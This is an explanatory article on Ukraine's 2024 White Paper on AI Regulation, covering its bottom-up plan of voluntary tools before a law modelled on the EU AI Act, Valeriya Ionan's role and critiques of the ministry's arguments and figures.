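# Valeriya Ionan and Ukraine's 2024 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation

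## How Ukraine came to write the white paper, 2020 to June 2024

On 25 June 2024, in the third year of Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation published the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* as a consultation document. It proposes two to three years of voluntary tools to help companies and the state prepare, followed by a binding law modelled on the European Union's AI Act. The ministry calls this sequence the bottom-up approach. Valeriya Ionan was then the ministry's deputy minister for European integration, and much of the plan depended on what the EU would ask of a country that wanted to join it.

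### The ministry and its officials

The ministry dates from 2019 and grew out of Volodymyr Zelenskyy's election promise of a "State in a Smartphone", a plan to put public services online. Mykhailo Fedorov ran it while the AI policy took shape. He was Minister of Digital Transformation and a deputy prime minister responsible for innovation, education, science and technology, and he wrote the white paper's foreword. The ministry mostly turned to Oleksandr Bornyakov, another deputy minister, for comment on the detail of AI regulation, and quoted him at each main step between October 2023 and June 2024.

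Ionan joined the ministry at 28, when it opened, after co-founding a marketing agency and a local media outlet for entrepreneurs, according to Delphi Economic Forum's *Valeriya Ionan*. e-Governance Conference's *Valeriya Ionan*, a 2024 speaker profile, lists her responsibilities as the national digital literacy programme, the digital transformation of small businesses and the regions, innovation coordination, and leadership of the European integration and international relations teams.

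AI regulation is not on that list by name. Her connection to it was through Ukraine's EU accession. According to the Atlantic Council's *Valeriya Ionan*, she coordinated and represented Ukraine's position in the accession negotiations on digital policy and media. The Cabinet dismissed her from the post in May 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet dismisses Dpty Min of Digital Transformation for European Integration Ionan* (2025). Neither the white paper's credits nor the ministry's announcement of it names her, so it is safer to describe her as the official who handled the European side of the policy than as the paper's author.

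### The law Ukraine planned to copy

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets a single body of rules for AI systems across the EU's internal market. Its opening recital, in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), gives two purposes: to let AI products move freely between member states, and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The duties grow with the risk, and the European Commission distinguishes four levels:

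- The Act bans some practices outright, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces.
- It allows high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit, but only if the provider meets strict conditions. These include risk assessment, good-quality data, activity logs, technical documentation and human oversight.
- Some systems carry a duty of openness. A chatbot's users should know that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes need a label.
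- Everything else, from spam filters to video games, faces no new rules. Most AI systems in use in the EU are of this kind.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and on which other companies build their own systems.

As adopted, the Act was to take effect in stages over three years. The clause that fixed the dates, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), brought in the bans on 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Most of the remainder was to apply from 2 August 2026. High-risk systems built into products that already had their own EU safety rules got a further year, until 2 August 2027. (The EU postponed the high-risk dates in 2026.)

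The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). It also applies to providers and users outside the EU when people inside the EU use the system's output. A Kyiv firm that sells recruitment software to an employer in Warsaw would therefore have to comply whether or not Ukraine had its own AI law. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which mattered to Ukraine's government because the country was at war.

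The Act would not apply to companies that sell only in Ukraine until the country joined the EU. An EU regulation applies directly in member states, without national legislation. A candidate country has to write the same rules into its own laws before it joins, a process known as transposition, and the regulation replaces those laws on the day of accession.

In April 2024, EU officials met with Ukraine and Moldova to explain how candidates should adopt EU digital law, and ruled out waiting for membership to transpose the AI Act. By the ministry's account, the EU side wanted the act transposed early so that AI would not go unregulated in the meantime. It also wanted a supervisory body to have some experience by the time the regulation applied directly. The officials did not accept an AI treaty from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, as a substitute. However,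 they set no dates for individual provisions to take effect, and the ministry took this as room to phase them in.

### From Strasbourg to the roadmap

By then Ukrainian officials had been discussing AI law abroad for about four years. In 2020 and 2021 Ukraine took part in the Council of Europe's Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which examined whether Europe needed legal rules for AI and whether they were feasible. Ukraine also joined its permanent successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe set up to draft the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, the treaty that the EU officials later judged insufficient. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has more members, so Ukraine could take part in its negotiations years before it could hope to take part in the EU's.

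According to the ministry, governments first considered two light options, which were to issue ethical guidance or to extend existing law, especially data protection law, to cover AI. By 2024, many countries and the EU had settled on binding rules. In Ukraine, the debate became public only in 2023.

An expert committee on AI attached to the Ministry of Digital Transformation did the domestic work. Its members came from specialist companies, science and education. The committee considered relying on existing legislation instead of a special law, and it prompted a strategy session with Ukrainian AI companies. It produced the roadmap that the ministry released on 6 October 2023, *Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні* ("Roadmap for the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine").

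The roadmap is a short set of slides that already contains most of the white paper's structure. Three of its five goals became the goals of the white paper: competitive businesses, human rights and European integration. The other two were a national brand in AI and a culture of self-regulation. The roadmap divides the work into two tracks.

The voluntary track ran from 2023 to 2025. The ministry would prepare general guidance, then guidance for particular sectors, and would draft a white paper, consult on it and publish it. It would join a pilot of HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and adapt the method for Ukraine. It would encourage companies to sign codes of conduct and would use labels for AI systems. It would also launch a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies test products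 with official help on compliance.

The law-drafting track was to begin in 2024, once the EU had adopted its AI Act. The slides give only a "possible" timeline, which runs to 2027 and shows Ukraine adopting the Act's provisions in stages, with intermediate marks of 20% and 50%. They do not specify which provisions make up either share. Ukrainian drafters had one firm rule, which was not to contradict the Act or mix its requirements with those of other countries' laws.

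The roadmap gives two accounts of when a law would become necessary. In the first, the law should come once companies already have the tools to prepare and the existing protections for citizens have become insufficient. In the second, Ukraine will have to implement the AI Act sooner or later as a condition of European integration, probably at about the time the EU demands it. The second account makes the condition about existing protections matter little, since accession would require the law even if those protections held up well. The EU made its demand six months later, at the April meeting.

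Fedorov and Bornyakov presented the plan differently. In the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), Fedorov focused on the war, saying that AI was helping to track Russian troops and equipment, shoot down missiles and guide drones. Bornyakov talked about codes of conduct and guidance for business. Ukrinform's *Ukraine develops AI regulation roadmap* reported that Fedorov also made an economic case for the eventual law, arguing that identical legal regimes would make it easier to work with European partners and attract investment.

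### Declarations and early guidance

A month after the roadmap, Ukraine signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI safety from the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in early November 2023. The United States and China also signed, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine signs intl declaration on safe use of AI* (2023). Heorhii Dubynskyi, also a deputy minister, signed for Ukraine. The signatories promised to cooperate on safety research and favoured risk-based rules, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety* (2023). In May 2024 Dubynskyi represented Ukraine at the follow-up summit in Seoul, where 27 countries and the EU joined a ministerial statement on safety, innovation and inclusiveness, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine joins global cooperation on secure AI development*.

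The white paper cites the Bletchley declaration as a sign that the bottom-up approach fits international thinking. It does fit, but the declaration is so general that it is as compatible with an early law as with a late one. The ministry's participation in the summits shows that it wanted a place in the international discussion, but decisions made in Brussels shaped Ukraine's timetable.

At home, the ministry had meanwhile started on the voluntary track. Its first guidance for a single sector covered the responsible use of AI in the media. On 14 February 2024 it followed this with advice on human rights and personal data. Experts from EU4DigitalUA, an EU-funded project, wrote the advice with the ministry and the Office of the Ombudsman, Ukraine's parliamentary commissioner for human rights. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Artificial intelligence and human rights* (2024)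 is intended for companies and government agencies. It covers international principles, the law in the EU and the United States, and how an organisation should govern its own AI systems.

Both documents are soft law, so no court will enforce the expectations they state. But the second relies on a statute that was already binding, Ukraine's data protection law, which gives people a right to protection from automated decisions with legal consequences for them. The ministry stresses in the white paper that the lack of an AI law excuses nobody from obeying the data protection law. Some rules would therefore apply in the years before the new law, at least where personal data was involved.

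### What the public thought

The ministry used surveys by the polling company Kantar Ukraine to show that Ukrainians wanted regulation. Forty-five percent of citizens thought a law on AI was necessary, 14% opposed one and 41% were undecided. Support was higher among people with above-average finances (53%) and with higher education (51%).

The white paper gives neither a date nor a sample size for this question, though it gives both for other Kantar results. In April and October 2023, Kantar ran online surveys of 1,000 people each, aged 18 to 55, in cities of 50,000 people or more, outside the occupied territories and war zones. If the question about a law went to a similar sample, the result leaves out people in villages and small towns and everyone over 55, and "45% of Ukrainian citizens" is too broad a description.

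| Kantar Ukraine finding cited in the white paper | Date | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50% had a positive attitude to AI | April 2023 | 1,000 |
| 73% agreed that AI can make life easier for humanity | October 2023 | 1,000 |
| 78.7% knew what AI is; 29.1% used it | January 2024 | not given |
| 34.1% trusted text written by AI; 25.4% did not | not given | not given |
| 45% wanted an AI law; 14% opposed one; 41% were undecided | not given | not given |

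The figures on trust and knowledge match those in a report by the technology news site ITC.ua, which dates the survey to February 2024 and does not mention a question about a law. The white paper charts Ukrainians' "main fears" about AI, headed by the loss of jobs at 18% and human degradation at 15%. ITC.ua gives the same two percentages in a list of things that people associate with AI, well below "technological development" and "the future", at 35% each. The ministry seems to have taken the negative answers from a general question and relabelled them as fears.

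Among people who had a view on the law, supporters outnumbered opponents by about three to one. But supporters were short of a majority, and nearly as many people had no view as supported it. The result suggests that a law would meet little popular resistance, but it is not evidence of public pressure for one. It also has no bearing on whether a law should come at once or after three years, since Kantar's question, as the ministry reports it, did not ask about timing.

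### What kind of document it is

Before publication, the ministry also tested its ideas on foreign readers, including national delegations to the Council of Europe's AI committee, representatives of EU institutions and European think tanks. The credits attribute the "development of the publication" to Hodii Rumiantsev and list no other author, but the whole text is written in the ministry's name.

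Two foreign aid projects paid for the white paper. One, funded by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), was on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The other, supported by USAID and UK Dev, the British government's development assistance, was on digital transformation. The paper includes a standard disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of USAID or the US government.

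The June 2024 text is a "version for consultation". The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine gave readers three months to respond and reserved the right to extend that period. It planned to then revise the text into a final version that the state and business could both treat as an agreed guide. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (2024), the ministry's announcement of the paper, Bornyakov called the plan a "soft approach" and warned that drastic moves could slow the sector down.

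The white paper creates no duties for companies and does not oblige parliament, or even the ministry, to keep to its dates. In many countries a white paper is a formal statement of government policy, but this one carries a notice on its second page that it is "analytical material" and should not be considered an analytical document of public policy in the sense of Ukraine's Law on Law-Making Activity. Ukrainian officials have nonetheless given it a good deal of weight since. In the OECD's *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of national AI policies, Ukraine's contact point describes the white paper as a key framework for the country's AI policy.

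## What the white paper proposed

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine treated the white paper's three goals (competitive businesses, human rights and European integration) as equally important. It acknowledged that business interests and human rights conflict. More safeguards mean more obligations for those who build or use AI, and no approach can fully serve both interests. To address this conflict, the ministry proposed adopting a strict law at a later date.

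### Why a European law

The ministry's human rights concerns included fraud, deepfakes, manipulation, and biased systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or state aid. It thought only a binding law could protect people properly. It also said that Ukrainians were dying for their European choice, and that officials had "no moral right" to obstruct EU accession to give one part of the digital economy an advantage. According to the ministry, only some of the businesses it consulted were sceptical of the EU AI Act, but it gave no figures.

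The ministry rejected lighter regulatory models, such as Britain's and Japan's, because neither country has EU accession commitments and both have large home markets, so their governments can write rules for domestic needs. It argued that Ukraine's AI companies focus on foreign markets, and cited a study in which 94 of the surveyed companies (43%) had headquarters in Ukraine and 125 (57%) abroad. Thirty-four companies (15%) built joint products or parts of other firms' products, and the ministry expected EU partners to avoid a Ukrainian supplier whose work could expose them to penalties.

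The 57% figure supports copying EU law but has no bearing on when to do it. Ukrinform's *Ukraine second in Central and Eastern Europe by number of AI companies* gives the study's total as 243 companies, 24 more than the headquarters count covers. Even if all 24 were based in Ukraine, 51% of the total would still have headquarters abroad. But a headquarters is a poor guide to where a company's customers are, since a firm based in Delaware may sell mostly to Americans and one based in Kyiv mostly to Germans.

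The ministry also relied on the Brussels effect, the tendency of companies that sell in the EU to follow EU rules everywhere because making a separate version for each market costs more. If the effect is strong, though, exporters will comply with the AI Act whether or not Ukraine copies it. A Ukrainian law would mainly affect companies that sell only in Ukraine and the people they use AI to assess, so it is more necessary for protecting human rights than for promoting exports.

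### Why not yet

The ministry's first argument for waiting was that lawmakers lacked experience. It said most digital laws had an offline precedent. E-commerce law grew out of trade law, and data protection law dates back to handwritten hospital files. AI had no comparable precedent, so the ministry argued that Ukraine would be "starting almost from scratch" and should learn from other people's mistakes.

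This is a good reason not to invent a law, but the ministry planned to copy a text that EU lawmakers had spent years negotiating. The subject was also not entirely new, since discrimination in hiring, one of the ministry's examples, is much older than AI.

Waiting had some value because the EU's law was untested. European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026) cites Stanislav Yukhymenko of the Institute for Economic Research and Policy Consulting, who wrote that the EU was not keeping to its original schedule and that Brussels had acknowledged the schedule was too optimistic. If Ukraine had copied the original dates into its own law in 2024, it might have had to amend them. Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026), in *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, list uncertainty about the Act among the reasons for the ministry's gradual approach. They are referring to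 an EU simplification package that came after the white paper, so this reason supports the delay only in hindsight.

The ministry's other reason was that Ukraine could not afford a regulator. It argued that a ban and a right to sue work too slowly to stop harm online. It compared AI discrimination to online images of child abuse. The child suffers again each time someone views the image, so a court order to remove it comes too late. A biased AI system likewise keeps discriminating until someone with authority orders a stop. That requires a regulator with money, trained staff and a separate law setting out its powers. The British government planned to spend £10 million just on strengthening existing regulators, and the ministry said wartime Ukraine could not find even a proportionate sum.

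According to Ukrinform, the study of the AI sector counted about 5,200 specialists in January 2024 and found that wartime emigration had left a shortage of qualified people.

The argument about resources is more convincing than the one about experience. But the British money was for existing regulators, and the ministry does not discuss whether Ukraine could have given an existing body, such as the Ombudsman's office, limited powers over AI. The white paper also contains no cost estimate for a Ukrainian regulator and no test of when the state would be ready for one, so the same argument could justify a delay of more than three years.

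### Could anyone have enforced an early law?

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine argued that an early law would not protect people, because the state could not trace every offender and so could not impose fines or bans for every offending product. It said that companies preparing voluntarily would do much more for human rights, though indirectly, than sanctions the state could not enforce.

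No regulator catches every offender, even in peacetime. Tax offices audit a fraction of returns, and most people still file. A law can work if enough companies change what they do for fear of a penalty. It can also work without inspectors, because a state agency can refuse to buy a system that breaks the law and a rejected job applicant can sue. The ministry is right that courts are slow, but a voluntary code may give the applicant no grounds to sue.

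The claim about voluntary preparation also has a selection problem. Companies that volunteer for an assessment are likely to be careful already, and a dishonest company can ignore all the tools. The ministry presents no data showing that the indirect effect would be larger.

In the white paper, the ministry compares only two options, adopting the whole EU AI Act at once or having no AI law for several years. Yet elsewhere in the paper it accepts that provisions can take effect in steps. A short early law could have banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and left the expensive duties for later, roughly the order the EU chose. The ministry makes a fair case against adopting the full Act immediately but gives much less reason to reject a short early law.

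### How the voluntary tools fit together

An invented example helps to show what the ministry had in mind for the first two to three years. Suppose that a ten-person start-up in Lviv has built a program that ranks job applicants, and wants to sell it in Ukraine first and the EU later. (This is an illustration. Neither the company nor the program exists.)

The start-up would begin with the **human rights impact assessment**, a set of questions used to rate an AI system low, medium or high. Companies could use it on their own, and it would also suit systems that the state builds or uses. The ministry planned mainly to adapt foreign methods and to join the pilot of HUDERIA, which the white paper does not name. The ministry warned that rating an AI system is harder and takes more resources than assessing how an organisation processes personal data.

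The white paper does not include the questions, so the start-up's rating is a guess. "High" seems likely, since people could miss out on jobs because of the program and the ministry lists automated hiring decisions as an example of dangerous bias. But the rating would not be a legal category. The AI Act treats software that sorts job applications as high-risk largely because of its purpose, and a "medium" rating in Ukraine would not reduce the company's duties in Poland.

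A high rating would make the start-up a good candidate for the **regulatory sandbox**, because the state could handle only a limited number of products and would favour those with a medium or high impact on human rights. Other criteria would include a product's social significance, and start-ups and small and medium-sized businesses would get some preference. Inside the sandbox, the company would develop or test its program with help from experts, who would check it against the full range of future requirements. They would use the AI Act, since Ukraine had no such law of its own.

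The ministry also expected the sandbox and the assessments to show officials which products were on the market and how risky they were, and to build the future regulator's skills. It did not say which body would become the regulator, so the officials who gained the experience might not be the ones who later needed it.

If the sandbox had no room, the start-up could use the **legal advisory platform**, where it would receive recommendations based on its rating. Its own lawyers could carry them out, or a law firm could help free of charge. The ministry considered the rating essential because nobody can advise a company on its duties without knowing how much risk its product poses.

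If the start-up had instead built a program that only corrects the spelling in job advertisements, its risk rating would probably be low. The company would have little chance of a place in the sandbox, and the platform would offer it few recommendations. It makes sense to concentrate help on the products that could do the most damage and will later face the heaviest duties. But a company that underestimates its product's risk could miss the help it needs, which is one reason the ministry's promise to assist with assessments matters.

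The other tools do not depend on the rating. For **voluntary labelling**, the start-up would fill in a web form about its training data, its algorithms and the range of decisions the program can make. It could add details on privacy, human checks, measures against bias and how to interpret the results. The form would generate a label for the company's website that links to the disclosure, published as open data. The start-up could decide how much to reveal. The ministry compared this to food labelling, although food manufacturers cannot usually choose which ingredients to list. The label would not certify that the program was safe or fair.

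**Guidance** was meant for companies and citizens to follow in the meantime. General guidance would address problems common to most AI systems, perhaps with separate versions for public bodies and private companies. Sectoral guidance would cover fields such as journalism, healthcare and law enforcement, and the ministry expected it to remain useful once a law existed. The ministry conceded that guidance was no substitute for binding rules and that it had no better tool at the time.

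The start-up could also sign a **code of conduct**. The ministry offered to draft one if the industry asked, and relied on companies' concern for their reputations to make them follow it. It had no power to demand reports from signatories, so it suggested voluntary reports or quarterly meetings and asked readers for other ideas. Customers would need some check of this kind to tell whether a signatory was following the code.

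Finally, the **Responsible AI Centre** would be a web portal where the start-up could take the assessment, apply to the sandbox, label its program and sign the code. Citizens could take a course there on using AI safely.

The white paper does not give dates for the individual tools. *Regulation*, a later page on the AI website of the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, gives dates for most of them.

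| Tool | Role of the impact rating | Dates on the ministry's website |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights impact assessment | Produces the rating | Pilot 2023–2024; adaptation for Ukraine 2024–2026 |
| Regulatory sandbox | Medium and high ratings get priority | Preparation 2023–2025; launch 2025–2026 |
| Legal advisory platform | Advice depends on the rating | None |
| Voluntary labelling | None | 2023–2026 |
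| General guidance | None | 2023–2024 |
| Sectoral guidance | None | 2024–2026 |
| Codes of conduct | None | 2023–2026 |
| Responsible AI Centre | None | None |

### The offer to large AI platforms

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation also wanted agreements with the largest AI companies while the country had no AI law. It borrowed the idea of a trusted flagger from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A person who believed that an AI service had violated their rights would complain to a Ukrainian civil society organisation. The organisation would check the complaint against the platform's terms of use and, if it found a violation, forward the complaint to the platform for priority treatment. Two digital rights groups, Digital Security Lab and the Center for Democracy and Rule of Law, had given their preliminary agreement.

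Users would get faster answers and platforms would have fewer complaints to read. But each platform would still make the final decision and judge complaints by its own terms instead of Ukrainian law.

The ministry claimed that four agreements, with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS and Google, could cover about 84% of possible human rights violations. It took the number from the market research firm IoT Analytics, in whose 2023 figures for generative AI models and platforms the four largest market shares were 39%, 30%, 8% and 7%. *NVIDIA, OpenAI & Microsoft leading in generative AI market* (Williams, 2023) attributes the first three to OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS.

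Market share does not measure how much harm a company's AI causes. These figures are also global and cover only generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Many systems that score borrowers or recognise faces are not generative. Kantar's list of the top AI products in Ukraine in January 2024 put face recognition at 34%, just ahead of ChatGPT at 33%. Even ChatGPT may not be included in the 84%. The next edition of IoT Analytics' *The leading generative AI companies* excluded ChatGPT and other applications from the models and platforms market, and counted only what companies such as OpenAI earned from the underlying models and tools.

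To estimate coverage, the ministry would have needed to multiply three proportions:

*covered share = g × p × t*

Here *g* is the share of all AI-related violations that involve generative AI, *p* is the share of those that occur on the four platforms, and *t* is the share of those that breach the platforms' terms. The ministry's figure is correct only if *g* and *t* are both 100% and violations follow market share exactly. If *g* were 40%, *p* 84% and *t* 50%, the agreements would cover 0.40 × 0.84 × 0.50, or about 17%. (The 40% and 50% are invented to show the calculation.)

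The Lviv start-up shows why *t* could be low. Even if its program ran on an OpenAI model, a rejected applicant's complaint would mainly concern the start-up or the employer, and neither would have signed an agreement with the ministry. The figure's age matters less, because the same four companies still had 82% of the market in 2024 by IoT Analytics' count, although OpenAI's share had dropped to 9%.

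### From voluntary tools to a law

The ministry proposed to start drafting a Ukrainian version of the AI Act immediately after the EU adopted the original. The EU adopted it in May 2024, a month before the white paper came out, so drafting should have begun almost immediately. But the ministry also wrote that the law would be developed after companies had been given time and tools to prepare. The two statements are consistent only if officials were to draft the law during the voluntary stage and parliament was to adopt it afterwards.

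The law would then take effect in steps. The ministry expected to defer mainly the provisions that impose duties on most AI systems, giving companies more time to prepare and the state more time to set up a regulator. The start-up in Lviv might face few duties at home for some years after the law passed, while its sales in the EU would come under the AI Act on the EU's schedule.

This flexibility is based on what EU officials told Ukraine and Moldova in April 2024. The ministry calls the event an "explanatory meeting", which suggests it was part of the screening of candidate countries' laws. Moldpres' *Meetings of explanatory screening continue in Brussels* (2024) describes one such session on justice and security, where European Commission experts gave presentations to Moldovan officials.

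In the white paper's Ukrainian original, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine reports the EU as saying that transposing the AI Act was effectively the only path, a stronger message than in the English translation. Joining the Framework Convention could not replace transposition, because candidates have to adopt the EU's own law and the convention is another organisation's treaty. The EU also wanted a supervisory body in place before accession, so the ministry could postpone creating a regulator but not avoid it.

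The two versions also differ on dates. In the English version, the EU side had no requirements about when provisions identical to the Act should take effect. In the Ukrainian version, it did not require the *same* dates as the Act, which is a smaller concession that allows later dates without implying that any date would be acceptable. Both versions are the ministry's own account, and the ministry had an interest in finding flexibility.

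The white paper reuses the roadmap's "possible" timeline but omits the 100% figure that the roadmap gave for the AI Act in 2024. The timeline places Ukrainian draft laws in 2024, 2026 and 2027, with the figures 20% and 50% between them. A June 2025 update to BABL AI's *Ukrainian Minister Releases AI Roadmap* (2023) presents the timeline as a commitment to 20% alignment with the Act by 2026 and 50% by 2027.

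The ministry called the timeline possible, which falls short of a commitment. The percentages are also uncertain, because the chart has three Ukrainian drafts and only two figures. They could mean that Ukraine would have half the Act by 2027, or equally that it would have 20% in the 2024 draft, 50% in the 2026 draft and the whole Act in 2027. Neither the white paper nor the roadmap defines the percentages, so the chart is of little use for judging progress. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's later *AI regulation* gives simpler dates. It attributes to the white paper a plan for self-regulation by 2027 and legislation by 2030, although the white paper does not mention 2030.

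### The defence exemption

None of these rules would apply to defence, as Fedorov stated in his foreword. He wanted more innovations that would help Ukraine fight, and no limits on them. Mezha's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation presented the White Paper* (2024) reported the exemption prominently.

The ministry reasoned that Russia would not restrict its own military AI, so a law restricting Ukraine's would only put the country at a disadvantage. It argued that responsible military use of AI requires international humanitarian law, either a new convention or changes to existing ones, with an effective way to check that states comply.

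This is a strong argument against rules that would take a useful weapon away from one side, but a weaker one against rules that would make weapons more reliable. For example, a requirement to test a targeting system before use could protect Ukrainian soldiers and civilians whatever Russia did.

The ministry's exemption for "the defence sector" need not conflict with transposing the EU's AI Act, which has a similar exemption. But the Act exempts only systems used exclusively for such purposes. If the army and the police used the same face recognition system, the police's ordinary work with it would fall under the EU's rules. The ministry does not explain how it would treat such a system.

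## What Ionan said and how others responded

### Ionan's public statements

Ionan does not appear to have discussed the white paper in any published interview or article, though she may have done so on social media. Her most closely related statements are about EU accession and the use of AI in government.

The closest link is a two-day meeting in Brussels at which Ukrainian and EU officials compared Ukraine's digital and media laws with the EU's. *Ukraine’s Digital Drive Moves EU Accession Forward*, published by Digital State UA, a site that promotes the country's digital work abroad, does not date the meeting. Ionan was still deputy minister, so it took place no later than May 2025. She chaired the Ukrainian side, and Bornyakov presented AI, one of the 14 subjects. To prepare, the ministry and other government bodies had reviewed about 120 EU acts and written more than 120 pages of answers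 to a European Commission questionnaire. In her published comment, Ionan said that digital transformation could become "a key driver" of accession, but she did not mention the EU AI Act.

According to the same account, the Commission called Ukraine's progress in this area "well advanced". The supporting examples are EU recognition of Ukraine under the bloc's electronic identification rules, work on a digital identity wallet, and membership of the Digital Europe funding programme. None of them is about AI, so the praise is weak evidence of how close Ukraine was to meeting the AI Act.

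Ionan talked more about AI itself in GovStack's *Interview with the Deputy Minister for European Integration of Ukraine* (26 February 2025). GovStack is an initiative that helps governments build digital services from reusable parts. She wanted AI in every sector, from defence to healthcare, and described public services that would anticipate what citizens need. Her comments on protection covered data security and access for people with poor digital skills, but not what should happen when an AI system makes a wrong decision about someone.

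Ionan's best-known ambition is for Ukraine to be among the world's top three countries in developing and using AI by 2030. She described this as Ukraine's aim in *From Crisis to Digital Power*, an undated Google magazine interview. The interview lists her as adviser to the deputy prime minister, so it probably followed her dismissal from the ministry in May 2025. She also mentioned a national language model trained on Ukrainian data, tools for reviewing legal documents, and a chatbot for entrepreneurs that would soon help them write business plans and "navigate regulations". This was her only reference to regulations in the interview, and it was about helping businesses follow them.

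Google published the interview and had a stake in its subject. The ministry wanted an agreement with the company on handling complaints about AI. One question asked Ionan to describe the value of Ukraine's partnership with Google, and she praised the partnership warmly.

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* presents Ionan's 2030 goal as the ministry's mission. She did not say in the interview which ranking or measure would be used to judge whether Ukraine had succeeded. By November 2026, her author page at 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news outlet, described her as a technology entrepreneur and former deputy minister. Her columns there included one on building a virtual team of AI assistants.

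Her plans matter to the white paper because they would make the state a major user of AI, with duties of its own under a future law. For example, Ukraine has an online service called eRecovery, through which people report damage to their homes and seek compensation. A chatbot that explained the form would carry light duties under the AI Act. A system that decided who got paid would be much more serious. (Ionan did not propose such a system.)

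### How Fedorov and Bornyakov made the case

Fedorov argued for gradual regulation most fully in *Ukraine’s AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*, an Atlantic Council article he wrote soon after the ministry released the roadmap. He wrote that adopting rules quickly is always risky in a fast-moving field. The first stage would carry no penalties, and companies would learn to check the ethics of their own systems.

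In the same article he warned that uncontrolled AI could bring identity theft and false information on an unprecedented scale. Ordinary criminal law covers some of this, but the voluntary tools would do little to prevent it, since fraudsters have no reason to sign a code of conduct. Fedorov relied on the later law to address these risks, and said it should ensure the highest levels of human rights protection.

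He also wrote that matching EU law would let Ukrainian companies enter European markets "with ease", which overstates the benefit. A company that already follows an identical law at home would have less to change, but it would still have to meet the Act's conditions for high-risk systems.

In his foreword to the white paper, Fedorov called for "maximum deregulation" and for harmonising Ukraine's law with the EU's. These aims conflict, and the plan reconciles them only by postponing harmonisation.

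In his comment for the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine at the launch, Bornyakov said that tools would come first and a law second, and he made no promise about Ukraine's place in the world.

Ionan's ambition is compatible with their case, since a country that wants to build and use much more AI by 2030 may well prefer to delay new duties. In October 2025 the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine gave 2030 as the date for aligning AI legislation with EU standards, so Ukraine could do most of the work of reaching the top three before the full law applied.

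This gives the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine a motive for delay that it did not discuss in the white paper. The ministry wrote there that the state had no vested interest in any particular approach and mainly wanted to balance the interests of business and citizens. But the ministry also builds AI services, promotes the AI industry and drafts the rules for both. Its arguments may still be right, but people with other interests needed to test them, and the consultation gave them a chance to do so.

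### The consultation

The consultation opened on 25 June 2024 and was due to last three months. People could reply by email in any format or fill in an online form. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine invited comments from government bodies, businesses, academics and anyone else interested.

The White Paper made only a few specific requests, mainly for ideas on how to monitor companies that had signed a voluntary code. It also asked civil society organisations to come forward if they wanted to pass users' complaints to the large AI platforms, and said the Ministry of Digital Transformation would consider other ways to protect users. It did not specifically ask whether a binding law should come sooner, although the timing of that law was the most important choice in the paper.

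The ministry had consulted people before it published the paper, so the views it reported from those talks are not responses to the paper itself. It wrote that only a certain share of businesses were sceptical of the EU's rules and that most "understand this component of our approach". It did not name the businesses or say what it had asked them. Businesses that understand the approach may also not support it. A company director may accept that Ukraine has to copy the AI Act to join the EU and still expect the Act to hurt the company.

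The ministry added that this understanding depended largely on knowing the nature of Ukraine's AI market. This implies that some of the scepticism came from a lack of information. That may be true, but a company that sells only in Ukraine could know the market well and still object, because it would face new costs without gaining EU customers.

It is unclear what came of the consultation, or whether the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine published the submissions, a summary of them or a final version. A timetable on the ministry's website places consultation and publication in 2024–2025. But in November 2025, about 14 months after the original deadline, *Reviewing Ukraine's Whitepaper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Vitek, 2025) still relied on the consultation version.

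One possible sign of a revision is the 2030 date, which the ministry said came from the white paper but which is not in the June 2024 text. The date could come from a later version, but it is just as possible that officials attributed a newer plan to the older document.

Companies still don't have the agreed final version that the ministry promised, so they have only its proposal to plan from. Parliament's research service has already used the white paper as the detailed account of Ukraine's approach in a note comparing AI regulation in Ukraine and India.

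### Lawyers and outside reviewers

Lawyers mostly explained the paper or approved of it. Sergiy Barbashyn of the Ukrainian National Bar Association (UNBA) presented the plan to foreign colleagues at a meeting of young European lawyers in London on 26–29 September 2024, just after the original deadline. UNBA's *AI regulation in Ukraine* (2024) reports that he most emphasized placing each AI system in the correct EU risk category, because a mistake could lead to fines and damage a company's reputation. In March 2026, Kozhukhar and Petrenko of the Kyiv law firm AVELLUM called the bottom-up approach "pragmatic".

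Barbashyn's point raises a practical problem with the ministry's impact assessment, whose three ratings do not match the EU's four legal categories. The ministry promised help with the assessment, but a company could complete it and still need a lawyer to determine which EU category applied.

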